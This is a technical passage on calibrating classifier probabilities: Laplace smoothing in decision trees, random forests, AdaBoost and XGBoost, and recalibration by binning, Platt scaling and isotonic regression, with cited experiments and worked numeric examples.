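The Laplace estimate can improve the ranking because it takes leaf size into account. Raw frequencies give a score of 1 to both a leaf with 3 positives in 3 and one with 50 in 50. The Laplace estimate gives them 0.80 and 0.98, so the leaf with more evidence ranks higher. It also ranks a leaf with 45 positives in 50 (0.88) above the one with 3 in 3, which reverses their raw order. At a base rate of 5 percent, the Laplace estimate can improve the order of the cases even while making a small leaf's score less accurate as a probability.

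Some evidence concerns the probabilities themselves. Provost and Domingos cite a 1999 study by Bauer and Kohavi, who used a squared error that equals the Brier score when there are two classes. Over 14 data sets, a form of Laplace smoothing lowered the average error of unpruned trees from 0.107 to 0.100. Zadrozny and Elkan found little benefit from Laplace smoothing on data with a rare positive class.

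Margineantu and Dietterich show that trees can rank cases well but estimate their probabilities badly. They drew 1,000 training cases from two overlapping bell curves, so they knew the true probabilities, and used Provost and Domingos's unpruned trees with Laplace smoothing, averaged over 30 resamples (bagging). The scores rose almost steadily with the true probability, so the ranking was good. But they all lay between 0.3 and 0.7, while the true probabilities ran from 0 to 1.

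Smoothing caused part of this compression. A leaf could have as few as two cases, and the Laplace estimate then lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Yet when Margineantu and Dietterich left out the smoothing, the ranking became clearly worse. Since no score is below 0.3, a user who treats every case with a probability above 0.2 as positive would treat all cases as positive. The order of the scores still contains the information needed, and a function that stretches their range could recover much of it.

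Their own alternative grows a separate path for each new case, tries several good questions at each step and averages the results. Its scores covered the whole range and lay around the correct values, but cases with almost the same true probability could get scores more than 0.2 apart. With randomly generated costs for each kind of error, it had lower costs more often than the smoothed trees did on 15 of 16 real data sets. Roughly correct scores were therefore more useful than a smoother ranking for decisions that depend on a threshold. The drawback is that the method has to grow new paths for every prediction.

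### The size and stability of a single tree

If small leaves cause most of the extreme frequencies, growing a tree with larger leaves could reduce the problem. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, using simulated data for which they knew the true probabilities. They grew CART trees on 10,000 training cases with two features, varied the minimum number of cases per leaf, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They measured calibration error as the average gap between the scores and a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes, which is similar to ECE without bins.

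| Tree | Average number of leaves | AUC | Brier score | Calibration error | Mean squared distance from the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5 | 0.720 | 0.212 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Best Brier score on validation data | 31 | 0.750 | 0.203 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Closest distribution of scores | 97 | 0.741 | 0.207 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| Largest | 1,999 | 0.629 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.134 |

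The largest trees had about five training cases per leaf, and their scores clustered near 0 and 1. Trees with about 30 leaves averaged more than 300 cases per leaf, and their leaf frequencies were almost calibrated without smoothing. The smallest trees were calibrated slightly better still, but the squared distance between their five scores and the true probabilities was three times as large. Choosing tree size by calibration error alone would therefore favour trees that are too coarse.

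Fernandes Machado and colleagues instead recommend choosing the tree whose overall distribution of scores most resembles the distribution of the true probabilities. This led to trees with 97 leaves on average. But the table shows that the scores from these trees were twice as far from the true probabilities, case by case, as those from trees chosen by Brier score. A classifier can produce the right mix of high and low scores and still give them to the wrong cases. The true distribution is also unknown outside a simulation, so a user would have to guess it or estimate it with another model, whereas the Brier score requires only labelled validation cases.

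A well-chosen size does not make the scores of individual cases stable. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, asked how much a case's score would change if chance had produced different training labels. He fitted a logistic regression to each of three data sets on credit and bank marketing and treated its probabilities as the true ones. For each data set, he drew 200 new sets of labels from these probabilities and grew a tree on each set. He divided the variance of the scores into noise within the leaves, p(1 − p)/n, and variation caused by changes in the tree's structure.

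| Data set | Variance within leaves | Variance from the structure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards in Taiwan | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 15 |
| Home equity loans | 0.0015 | 0.0105 | 7 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 13 |

For the home equity loans, the structural part corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10, so an applicant's score could easily be 0.2 in one tree and 0.3 in another. Larger leaves reduced the noise within leaves, but log-loss rose as the trees became too coarse. Fresh labels for the leaves would not remove the structural variation either, because the questions higher in the tree still decide which cases share a leaf with the applicant. Cavus suggests stronger pruning or averaging over many trees.

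## Does averaging or boosting many trees give calibrated probabilities?

Averaging many trees, which Cavus suggests as a remedy for unstable scores, can greatly improve the probabilities even when it doesn't make the predicted labels more accurate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares a single decision tree with a random forest on a standard data set about cars. The tree classified 91.7 percent of cases correctly and the forest 90.4 percent. But the tree's wrong predictions had probabilities near 1, so its log-loss was 3.00, compared with 0.34 for the forest.

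### Bagging and random forests

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", grows each tree on its own random sample of N cases, drawn with replacement from the N training cases. The chance that a sample leaves out a particular case is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37 unless N is very small. Each tree therefore learns from about 63 percent of the cases, some of them repeated. The rest are the tree's out-of-bag cases.

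A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, adds a second source of randomness. At each node, the learner considers only a random subset of the features, often the square root of the total number, and picks the best question about them.

The extra randomness makes the trees less alike, which matters because averaging removes only the noise that the trees do not share. If each tree's score for a case has variance σ² and any two trees' scores have correlation ρ, the average of T trees has variance

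ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/T.

Suppose a single tree's score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 100 uncorrelated trees would have a standard deviation of 0.02. With a correlation of 0.25 between trees, it would be 0.10, and adding more trees would not bring it below that.

### Counting votes or averaging leaf frequencies

A forest can score a case by the vote share, which is the fraction of trees that predict the positive class, or by the average of the trees' leaf frequencies. If three trees have leaf frequencies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 for a case, the average is 0.60, but the vote share is 1 because all three trees predict the positive class.

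The vote share measures agreement among the trees. Suppose that the leaf frequencies for a case follow a bell curve around its true probability of 0.6. If their standard deviation is 0.05, 98 percent of the trees vote "positive", but if it is 0.2, only 69 percent do, even though the true probability is the same. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, give the extreme example of bagged stumps, which are trees with a single split. The stumps are so similar that almost all of them vote the same way, so the vote share goes to 0 or 1. The labels can still be excellent, since 251 correct votes out of 500 are enough to label a case correctly.

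Nielsen adds that estimating probabilities from vote shares requires many more trees than classes. With 100 trees and 25 classes, several classes may get no votes and therefore a probability of zero.

Averaging the trees' votes gives the same score as averaging their leaf frequencies if every leaf is pure, because each leaf frequency is then 0 or 1. This helps explain why vote shares often work as probabilities. In a fully grown tree, a leaf may hold a single training case, and the tree's vote is then that case's label. If that case and the new case have the same true probability p of being positive, the vote is positive with probability p. Averaging the votes of trees whose leaves hold different training cases then estimates p.

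Olson and Wyner show that the averaged leaf frequency is approximately the weighted share of training cases that are positive, where a case's weight depends on how many trees put it in the same leaf as the new case. A random forest is therefore a kind of nearest-neighbour method that learns its own measure of closeness. Its scores are noisy if only a few training cases carry most of the weight, and biased if those cases differ from the new one.

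Their simulation shows how large the bias can be. They drew 1,000 training cases with 50 features, of which only the first mattered. The true probability was 0.3 if that feature was negative and 0.7 otherwise. A single stump would have estimated these probabilities well. A forest that considered 30 random features at each node gave scores centred on 0.3 and 0.7, but when it considered only one, the scores clustered around 0.5. A path of ten questions about randomly chosen features has only an 18 percent chance of including the first feature, so most trees mixed the two groups. Both forests still had the lowest possible error rate, 30 percent. Olson and Wyner report the same pattern for averaged leaf frequencies, even with a very large training set.

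### Why averaging pulls scores towards the middle

When a case's true probability is near 0 or 1, the trees' errors have little room in one direction. If the true probability is 0, no tree can give a score below 0, so any error raises the forest's average. For example, if 90 trees give a score of 0 and ten give 0.3, the forest's score is 0.03. It would be exactly 0 only if every tree gave 0. When the true probability is 0.5, some trees can score too high and others too low, so their errors can cancel.

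Averaging also moves scores away from 0 and 1 when the trees' leaf frequencies are exact but the trees use different information. Suppose two yes-or-no features divide a population into four equal groups. One tree splits on feature A and the other on feature B.

| A | B | True probability | Tree using A | Tree using B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
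| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each tree is perfectly calibrated, but their average is not, since 90 percent of the cases with an average of 0.7 are positive. Each feature is separate evidence, so a case with both features should get a higher score than either tree gives it. Averaging can't produce that score, because an average is never higher than the higher of the two trees' scores.

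So calibrating each tree does not calibrate the forest. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite two studies from 2021 in which recalibrating the members of an ensemble before averaging generally made the final scores worse. Smoothing the leaves can add to the compression, as it did in Margineantu and Dietterich's experiment with bagged trees.

Henrik Boström compared the two kinds of forest in 2008. According to Shaker and Hüllermeier, he found that averaging leaf frequencies gave better accuracy and AUC, while counting votes gave better Brier scores. He attributed the difference to the pull towards the middle, and proposed moving each score a fraction of the way towards the more likely class. He chose the fraction by minimising the Brier score on a calibration set. With a fraction of 0.3, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.

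Single trees have the opposite fault, since their leaf frequencies are too extreme. The two errors can roughly cancel, which may be why Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found bagged trees well calibrated in their 2005 experiments. They may not cancel on other data, and the balance depends mostly on the depth of the trees.

### Tree depth and the case for tuning

Shaker and Hüllermeier studied tree depth on simulated data with known probabilities. They drew 1,000 cases with two features from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for each class. They compared forests limited to two, four and eight levels of questions, and the one with four came closest to the true probabilities. Shallower trees grouped dissimilar cases together, and deeper ones had noisier leaves. Increasing the number of trees from 5 to 50 and then to 500 reduced the scatter of the scores around the true values.

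More trees do not always help. When Shaker and Hüllermeier moved the two distributions closer together, a forest with scikit-learn's default settings, which grow trees until their leaves are pure, gave scores that were too extreme. So did a forest with five times as many trees. With only two features, deep trees tend to isolate the same few training cases around a new case, so additional trees bring in few new labels. The problem was smaller with more features, which made the trees more varied. If the distributions coincide, every case has a true probability of 0.5 and the best tree has no splits.

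Recalibration can correct such scores, or tuning can avoid them. Tuning means trying different settings for depth, leaf size and the number of features per node, and keeping the ones that do best in cross-validation. In a harder simulation with four clusters per class, Shaker and Hüllermeier varied the calibration set from 2 to 100 percent of the size of the training set. Even with the largest calibration set, no recalibrated forest came as close to the true probabilities as the tuned forest did.

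Shaker and Hüllermeier then compared the methods on 30 real data sets of 130 to 14,980 cases each. The table gives their averages for three forests without recalibration and for three recalibration methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, isotonic regression fits a rising step function, and Venn–Abers prediction combines two isotonic fits.

| Method | Brier score | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
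| Default forest, 100 trees | 0.086 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| Default settings, 500 trees | 0.085 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Tuned forest, 100 trees | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |

No method is best on all three measures. Shaker and Hüllermeier rank the methods on each data set and test whether the differences in rank could be due to chance. The tuned forest and the forest with 500 trees are in the leading group for both Brier score and log-loss. This supports their conclusion that a tuned forest matches or beats recalibrated ones.

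The tuned forest's average Brier score is mediocre because of one data set of brain-wave recordings, where tuning raised the score from 0.068 to 0.200 and cut accuracy from 93 to 72 percent. Without that data set, the tuned forest has the lowest average, 0.084, compared with 0.086 for the default forest and 0.087 for Platt scaling. Tuning therefore usually helped a little but made the forest much worse on one data set. A check on separate data would reveal such a failure.

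The comparison is narrower than the conclusion may suggest. On the brain-wave data, the forests with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction were all about 73 percent accurate, close to the tuned forest and far from the default one. These methods therefore appear to have been applied to the tuned forest, and the experiment mainly shows that recalibration adds little after tuning. The calibration sets were also small. Each contained a tenth of the data, so the largest had about 1,500 cases, and 12 of the 30 had 50 or fewer. With so few cases, isotonic regression can return probabilities of exactly zero or one, which explains its very high log-loss.

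Out-of-bag cases make it possible to recalibrate a forest without setting data aside. Each training case gets a score averaged over only the trees that did not learn from it, and the recalibration function is fitted to these scores. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's tests, this gave better Brier scores and log-loss than a separate calibration set for five of the six methods. However, each out-of-bag score comes from only about 37 percent of the trees, so it is somewhat noisier than the full forest's score. *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error* (Janitza and Hornung, 2018) reports that out-of-bag cases can make a forest look less accurate than it is, especially when there are few cases, many features and classes of equal size.

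### Fully grown forests in medical statistics

The question of tree depth also came up in medical statistics. A random forest that predicted the type of ovarian tumours was almost perfect on its training patients, which normally indicates severe overfitting, yet it did about as well as competing models on new patients. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*. They measured ranking with an extension of the AUC to several classes, which is the chance of correctly identifying the patient from a given class in a group with one patient from each class.

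| Prediction | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, training | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ovarian tumour | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Outcome of brain injury | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Type of stroke | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forest ranked new patients better than logistic regression for the tumours but worse for the other two problems. Maps of the scores showed what Barreñada and colleagues call "spikes of probability" around individual training patients who had the outcome. Where many such patients lay close together, the spikes merged into a region of higher risk, which was also useful for predicting risk in new patients. An isolated spike is a mistake but often does little harm, because few new patients fall exactly there.

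Resampling explains why the training results look so good. About 63 percent of the trees are trained on any given patient in the training set, and if those trees are deep, they reproduce the patient's outcome almost exactly. Suppose the other 37 percent give every patient a score of 0.4. Patients with the outcome then get an average score of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.4 = 0.78, and those without it get 0.37 × 0.4 = 0.15. The training AUC is 1, even though each tree gives the same score to every patient it was not trained on.

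Medical statisticians often use the calibration slope to measure whether scores are too extreme or too moderate. They convert each score s to log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), and fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds alone. A slope of 1 means that the scores have the right spread on average. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.

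Barreñada and colleagues simulated 48 populations with known true probabilities and trained forests on 200 or 4,000 cases, with a minimum node size of 2 or 20. The slope on training data was always above 1, for the same reason that the patients in the example get 0.78 and 0.15 instead of 1 and 0. The slope on new data ranged from 0.45 to 2.34, and the training slope did not predict it. More training data did not reliably bring the slope on new data closer to 1, and some forests with slopes above 1 after 200 cases had even higher slopes after 4,000.

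Where the training AUC was at least 0.99, the forests' AUC on new data typically fell 0.036 short of the best possible, compared with 0.013 in the other settings. The mean squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities was 0.010, compared with 0.006. Deep trees therefore did some harm, but less than the training results suggest. Barreñada and colleagues advise against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities. When they used log-loss to choose the minimum node size for their three medical data sets, they got 8, 261 and 591 patients, far above the usual defaults.

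This agrees with Shaker and Hüllermeier's simulations, in which an intermediate tree depth was best. On their real data, however, the default forests with fully grown trees had Brier scores almost as good as those of tuned forests, so the benefit of shallower trees varies a lot between problems.

### Why AdaBoost's scores bunch in the middle

Boosting grows trees one after another, each concentrating on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known early version, starts by giving every training case the same weight. It grows a tree and calculates its weighted error rate e, then gives that tree a vote of

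α = ½ log((1 − e) / e).

A tree with an error rate of 0.3 gets a vote of 0.42, one with 0.4 gets 0.20, and one with 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, gets 0. AdaBoost then raises the weights of the misclassified cases, lowers the weights of the others, and grows the next tree.

The raw score is the weighted share of positive votes, f = Σα × h / Σα, where α is a tree's weight and h is 1 if the tree predicts "positive" and 0 otherwise. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, examine how these scores change as the number of trees grows. On forest-cover data, the scores moved away from 0 and 1 and collected on either side of 0.5. After 1,024 rounds, the same had happened on seven of their eight problems. Some scores still approached 0 on the eighth, where only 3 percent of cases were positive. All eight reliability diagrams were S-shaped,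 because high scores underestimated the probability of a positive case and low scores overestimated it.

Later trees cause much of this bunching. They concentrate on difficult cases near the boundary between the classes, and some misclassify easy cases far from it. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana credit Schapire and colleagues with observing in 1998 that AdaBoost reduces the margin on easy cases to increase it on hard ones. As a result, the trees rarely vote unanimously, even on an easy case.

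### The logistic correction

The vote share is the wrong scale for a probability. Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed in 2000 which quantity AdaBoost does estimate. Let y be +1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, and let F be the total of the positive trees' votes minus the total of the negative trees' votes. AdaBoost reduces the average of exp(−yF). For a case with true probability p, the expected value is

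p × exp(−F) + (1 − p) × exp(F).

This is lowest when exp(2F) = p / (1 − p), so the best F is half the log-odds. Solving for p gives the logistic correction:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2F)).

The vote share is f = ½ + F / (2Σα), which gives another reason for the bunching. A case with p = 0.9 should have F = 1.10. If the votes of all the trees add up to 10 (Σα = 10), its vote share is only 0.55, and even a case with p = 0.99 gets only 0.61.

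The correction works for stumps because a sum of single splits usually cannot classify every training case correctly. The misclassified cases would have a very high penalty if F became too large, which keeps F within bounds. Full trees can usually separate the two classes completely. When they do, doubling F lowers the penalty for every training case, so no finite F is best and the training data no longer determine how confident the scores should be. A case with F = 3 already has a corrected score of 0.998.

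Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested the correction on eight problems, including letter recognition, particle physics and two medical data sets. They tried five kinds of stump and ten kinds of full tree, varied the number of rounds widely, and compared the best models for each method. They also tried a variant of boosting that minimises log-loss directly. The table gives the mean log-loss, which they call cross-entropy. The values must use base-2 logarithms, because some of the recalibrated models have a log-loss above 0.69, the value for a constant score of 0.5 with natural logarithms.

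| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |
| Logistic correction | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting with log-loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

For stumps, the three corrections worked about equally well, and the logistic correction needs no calibration data. The logistic correction was already less effective with two-level trees, and with full trees it was worse than no correction on seven of the eight problems. Minimising log-loss directly failed for full trees for the same reason, because log-loss on perfectly separated training data also keeps falling as the scores approach 0 and 1.

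Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and one choice of them gives exactly the logistic correction. But Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana fitted the parameters to cases the trees had not been trained on. Full trees misclassify enough of those cases to show how often a given vote is right. Recalibration reduced the log-loss of the boosted trees by about 21 percent and their squared error by about 13 percent.

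They also varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases. Recalibration improved the boosted trees even when the set was very small. With fewer than about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression because it fits only two parameters. All the calibration sets in Shaker and Hüllermeier's 30 comparisons were below this size.

### Boosting with log-loss and regularisation

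Current boosting libraries such as XGBoost usually minimise log-loss for classification, as the variant in the table did, but they restrain each tree. They add up numbers on the log-odds scale and convert the total z to a score with 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Each new tree corrects the errors of the current scores. In XGBoost, a leaf adds

η × Σ(y − s) / (Σ s(1 − s) + λ)

to the log-odds of its cases, where y is now 1 or 0, s is a case's current score, and the sums run over the training cases in the leaf. The learning rate η makes each step smaller, and λ reduces the steps of small leaves the most.

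Suppose a leaf contains five positive cases, each with a current score of 0.5. A single decision tree would give them a score of 1, the fraction of positives in the leaf. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, XGBoost adds 0.1 × 2.5 / (1.25 + 1) = 0.11 to their log-odds, which raises the score to 0.53. But if 100 successive trees isolate the same five cases in a leaf, the score climbs to about 0.97, and with 1,000 trees it reaches 0.998. Regularisation therefore slows the drift towards 0 and 1 but does not stop it, so the number of rounds still matters. Limits on depth and leaf size also matter, as do random subsets of cases and features, because they make it harder for successive trees to isolate the same few cases.

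Shaker and Hüllermeier tuned XGBoost with 100 trees on their 30 data sets, trying learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2 and several of these restraints. Without recalibration, its mean log-loss was 0.281, the lowest of the learners they compared, against 0.302 for the tuned forest and 1.084 for a tuned single tree. Its Brier score (0.087) was slightly worse than that of the forest with 500 trees (0.085).

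In recent clinical studies, neither random forests nor XGBoost is consistently better calibrated. In *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* (2026), a study of patients after cardiac arrest, XGBoost had a calibration slope of 0.96 and the random forest 1.36. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* (2026) reports the reverse, with 1.05 for the forest and 1.58 for XGBoost. In *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) tested six kinds of model on 3,199 new patients. The forest and XGBoost were the two best calibrated, although both overestimated the probability of a benign tumour on average.

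## How do Platt scaling, isotonic regression and related methods turn scores into probabilities?

AdaBoost's scores cluster around 0.5 and a single tree's leaf frequencies cluster near 0 and 1, but both can still rank cases well. Recalibration leaves the classifier unchanged and learns a function that turns its scores into observed frequencies. If 75 percent of the cases with a score of 0.6 are positive, the function should turn 0.6 into 0.75. Most methods need only scores and labels, so they work with any classifier. They differ mainly in the shapes the function can take.

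### Why the map needs cases the classifier has not seen

Scores usually match outcomes better on training cases than on new ones, so a map fitted to training scores corrects too little. A fully grown tree with pure leaves has perfect scores on its training cases, so a recalibration method fitted to them would leave the scores almost unchanged, even if only 75 percent of new cases with a score of 1 are positive.

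Platt gives a similar warning about support vector machines in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. Training gives many of the training cases a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new cases are unlikely to follow that pattern.

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, found that reusing the training cases for calibration often worked well on larger data sets. But it gave very poor results for bagged trees, which were otherwise the best of their six classifiers. A likely reason is that bagged trees largely reproduce the labels of their training cases.

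The simplest remedy is a separate calibration set. Platt suggests keeping 30 percent of the data out of training, which leaves less data to train the classifier. Cross-validation avoids this loss. One splits the data into three parts, trains on two, scores the third, and repeats until every case has a score from a classifier that was not trained on it.

In the scheme that Silva Filho and colleagues describe, each of the three classifiers gets its own map, and a new case gets the average of the three resulting probabilities. Alternatively, one can pool the held-out scores and fit a single map, as Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2017) do with five parts in *Probability Calibration Trees*. One can then apply this map to the scores of a classifier trained on all the data, though these may be distributed somewhat differently from the pooled scores because that classifier has learned from more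 cases. For random forests, out-of-bag scores serve the same purpose without extra training.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2001, divides the calibration cases into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the bin's share of positives. Suppose 1,000 calibration cases fall into ten bins of 100, and 80 of the 100 cases with scores between 0.62 and 0.71 are positive. Every new case with a score in that range gets a probability of 0.80.

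Each bin's value depends only on its own cases, so the map can take any shape, and a bin of higher scores can get a lower probability than the bin below it. Small bins give noisy estimates. If the true frequency in a bin is 0.8, the share of positives has a standard error of 0.04 with 100 cases and 0.09 with 20. Wider bins are less noisy but give the same probability to more dissimilar cases, which increases the grouping loss.

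Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of recalibration methods, describes a complication with the second kind for trees, which give many cases exactly the same score. If 60 percent of the cases have a score of 0, they must all go in the same bin, so a plan for ten equal-sized bins produces at most five bins.

Two refinements are designed to reduce the noise. Bayesian binning averages the results of many sets of bins, with more weight on those that fit the calibration labels better. Scaling-binning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed, first fits a smooth curve such as Platt's and then bins its output.

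### Platt scaling

Platt designed his method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. It turns a score s into

P = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)),

an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. A is normally negative, so that higher scores give higher probabilities. The curve crosses 0.5 at s = −B/A. With A = −2 and B = 1, for example, scores of −1, 0.5 and 2 become 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95.

Platt scaling chooses the values of A and B that maximise the likelihood of the calibration labels, so it is a logistic regression with the score as its only feature. Lin, Lin and Weng prove in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that the problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

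Platt's published procedure could still fail for numerical reasons. When a probability P is very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − P to zero, whose logarithm is infinite. On one of the two data sets Lin and colleagues tried, the procedure produced an average of 589 overflow errors per problem and ended with a slightly worse fit. Their more stable version became part of LIBSVM, a widely used program for support vector machines.

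A small calibration set may also contain two classes that the scores happen to separate perfectly. The likelihood then keeps rising as the curve gets steeper, and the best fit jumps straight from 0 to 1. Platt prevents this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with softened targets,

t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2),

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative calibration cases. These are the Laplace estimates for a group of N₊ cases that are all positive and a group of N₋ cases that are all negative. With 20 positives and 80 negatives, the targets are 0.955 and 0.012. With thousands of cases in each class, they hardly differ from 1 and 0.

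Platt's probabilities can fall outside the range between the two targets, although Vovk and colleagues state that they always lie within it. Suppose that four calibration cases have scores of −10, −1, 1 and 10, and that the two with positive scores belong to the positive class. The targets are 0.25 and 0.75, but the fitted curve gives 0.77 to a score of 10 and 0.99 to a score of 40. The softened targets keep the slope finite, so the probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, but they can still get close when scores are extreme.

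Kull and colleagues show that the sigmoid is exactly right if the scores in each class follow a bell curve and both curves have the same variance. For example, if the classes are equally common, the mean score is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and the variance is 1, the correct map is 1 / (1 + exp(−2s)), which turns a score of 1 into a probability of 0.88. In Platt's own data, the scores fell off roughly exponentially within each class, which also leads to a sigmoid.

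If the sigmoid has the wrong shape, more calibration data will not help. Vovk and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine that has unlimited training data and a very flexible boundary. Because of the hinge loss, almost all its scores are close to 1 or −1, depending on whether the true probability is above or below 0.5. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best sigmoid gives about 0.75 to scores near 1 and 0.25 to scores near −1. Its log-loss is 0.81 with base-2 logarithms, compared with 0.72 for the true probabilities. A more flexible map could use the small differences between the scores near 1.

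### Probabilities or log-odds

Many classifiers already give scores between 0 and 1. One can apply Platt's formula to such a score directly or first convert it to log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)). Berta and colleagues note that the software library scikit-learn uses the scores directly, and they find the conversion more natural. On log-odds, the formula becomes

log-odds of the new probability = α × log(s / (1 − s)) + β.

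With α = 1 and β = 0, every score stays the same. An α below 1 moves scores towards the middle, and an α above 1 moves them towards 0 and 1.

The earlier naive Bayes example, in which the model counts the same evidence three times, shows how much the choice can matter. The table shows each version's best fit for the four equal groups of patients, with unlimited calibration data.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
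|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Naive Bayes score | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Platt scaling on the scores | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Platt scaling on the log-odds | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Counting the evidence three times multiplies the log-odds by three, and setting α = 1/3 reverses this exactly. Correcting these scores requires a map that is steepest at the ends, where a sigmoid applied directly to the scores is flattest.

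Platt scaling can damage scores that are already correct if it is applied to them directly. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sigmoid with the lowest expected log-loss turns 0.3 into 0.26, 0.7 into 0.74 and 1 into 0.93. No choice of A and B would leave all the scores unchanged, because a sigmoid is not a straight line.

The log-odds version is not always the right one. For AdaBoost, the logistic correction makes the log-odds a linear function of the vote share, so Platt's formula works on the vote share directly. Log-odds are also infinite for scores of exactly 0 or 1, which decision trees often give. These scores first need smoothing or replacing with less extreme values, and the choice affects the result. Replacing 0 with 0.001 gives log-odds of −6.9, while replacing it with 10⁻¹⁵ gives −34.5, and a few values that extreme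 can largely determine the fitted slope.

Other methods vary the same formula. Temperature scaling, which is popular for neural networks, sets β to 0 and learns only α. Quadratic scaling adds a squared log-odds term, which suits bell curves with different variances in the two classes.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all maps from scores to probabilities with this property, it fits the one with the lowest squared error on the calibration cases. Menon and colleagues point out that this map also has the lowest log-loss. It is optimal for every other proper scoring rule too.

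The usual way to fit an isotonic regression is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It sorts the cases by score and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with the average of their labels. It repeats this until the estimates never decrease as the score rises. The table shows the steps for ten cases.

| Case, from lowest to highest score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
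|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling 5, 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pooling cases 6 and 7 creates a new violation because case 5 still has an estimate of 1, so all three cases end up in one block. Each final value is the share of positives in its block. Isotonic regression is therefore a form of histogram binning in which the calibration labels determine the bins.

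The ten different scores have become four different probabilities. On the calibration cases, the resulting ties raise the AUC from 0.83 to 0.90, because three of the four wrongly ordered pairs are now tied. This is little evidence of a gain on new cases, since the method used the labels of these same cases to place the ties. If the original order within a block was informative, the ties lower the AUC on new cases.

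A new score usually falls between two calibration scores, and many programs interpolate between their fitted values. This breaks some ties but leaves the map flat within each block. Centred isotonic regression places each block's value at the block's average score and draws straight lines between these points, which removes most of the flat sections.

The values of 0 and 1 at the ends are a more serious problem. Whenever the calibration case with the highest score is positive, every new case with a higher score gets a probability of 1, and a single negative case among them makes the log-loss infinite. If the true probability in that range is 0.8, the highest-scoring calibration case is positive 80 percent of the time. Vovk and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to 1,000 calibration cases from census data, and its log-loss on the test cases was infinite for all six classifiers.

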